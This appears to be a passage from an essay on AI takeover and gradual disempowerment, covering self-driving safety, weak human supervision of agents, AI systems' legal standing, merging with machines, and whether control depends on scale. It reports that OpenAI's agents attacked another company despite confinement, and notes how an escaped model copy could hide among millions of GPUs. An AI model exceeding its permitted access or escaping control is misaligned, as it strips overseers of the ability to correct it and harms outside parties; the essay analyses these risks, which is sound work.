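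Self-driving cars fit this account and are evidence against Hendrycks's view of competition. California suspended the permits of the operator Cruise in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise's owner later closed the service. Waymo, which had a better safety record, expanded. The unsafe product lost, partly because accidents on public streets are hard to hide.

Other evidence from 2026 is less comforting. According to Anthropic, the share of the company's research led by Claude rose from almost nothing to a quarter within six months, under human supervision. AI companies adopt AI sooner than anyone else, so this is weak evidence about hospitals. But it is unclear what human supervision amounts to when agents make more than a billion decisions in a month, since a person who spent one second on each would need 32 years without a break. OpenAI had the expertise and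 strong reasons to confine its agents, and they attacked another company anyway. OpenAI was still able to pause its training afterwards, so the access its agents had gained unintentionally had not given them the power to stop their owner from acting.

The law is another obstacle, since an AI system can't own property or make a contract in its own name. Hendrycks wants governments to avoid granting AI systems rights for the next several decades. Withholding rights protects people less than it seems to, because a company can hold a bank account and let an AI system decide how to spend the money. People could remain the legal owners of everything long after they had stopped making the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues think some systems may in effect come to own themselves.

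Slow adoption doesn't rule out gradual disempowerment, which would happen through many small decisions to delegate, most of them sensible on their own. Both accounts include people who check the machines' work, but they differ over whether those people would still be deciding anything. A supervisor who understands a proposal and can reject it has control, but one who approves every proposal because the earlier ones were always fine and there is no time to read the new ones has very little.

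### Joining the machines

People might avoid the contest by extending themselves with machines. Butler came to think of tools as extra limbs, and on that view a thousand AI assistants would be extra limbs of the person using them. Kulveit and colleagues similarly propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests in matters that move too fast for them.

But the human half of the partnership doesn't improve. A chess player now adds almost nothing to a chess program, and waiting for a person's approval makes a partnership slower than a machine acting alone. Brain implants won't help much if the brain produces only about 10 bits a second. Duvenaud told Gates that in his best outcome, people the economy no longer needed would become useful again as parts of a larger thinking system. But he thought this would have to happen "in a fake way", because their personalities and experience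 wouldn't add much.

If people could copy whole minds into computers, the copies would escape the brain's limits on speed and numbers. Kulveit and colleagues describe a book in which Hanson forecasts that competition would fill the economy with mostly short-lived copies of a few extremely productive people. Minds of human origin would then be in charge, but most people would have no more influence than if AI systems had won. Merging with machines would therefore change who wins, but more people would be among the winners only if access to the technology were widely shared.

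### Whether control depends on scale

Large numbers alone don't bring control, as bacteria and 150 billion cheap controller chips show. Nor does more compute, as long as the systems that have it follow orders and their owners can switch them off.

Control does not always require scale, either. If a government let a single program decide when to launch its nuclear weapons, that program would have power over millions of lives, and it could run on a laptop. A small number of people ruled India from the East India Company's offices. They had control because of their position, which included the right to tax and the soldiers those taxes paid for.

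Scale matters more for gradual disempowerment, because governments and companies stop needing people only when there are enough machines to do nearly all the work at a lower cost. A ruler who wanted an army that never refused an order would have to replace its soldiers with machines. The world has roughly 27 million soldiers, and by the middle estimate of brain compute, the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 already match 40 million brains. But the ruler would also need suitable software, robots and factories to build the robots, and people still run the factories. Scale is therefore close to necessary for gradual disempowerment, but it isn't sufficient, because people who still had votes, property and loyal courts could use the machines' output for their own purposes.

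Scale would help a takeover but would not be essential. More instances can make more attempts, which matters most for a party that starts with almost nothing. More hardware also gives a model more places to run. A model with a trillion weights fits in the memory of about 25 H100s, so an escaped copy would be hard to find among the millions of H100s in operation.

The number of chips and agents is a poor measure of how much control has shifted from people to AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how many major corporate decisions these systems make and how much money they spend without supervision. They also propose measuring how complex laws have become, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand them. Increases in AI decision-making and unsupervised spending would be more worrying if people could no longer reverse the decisions they disliked.
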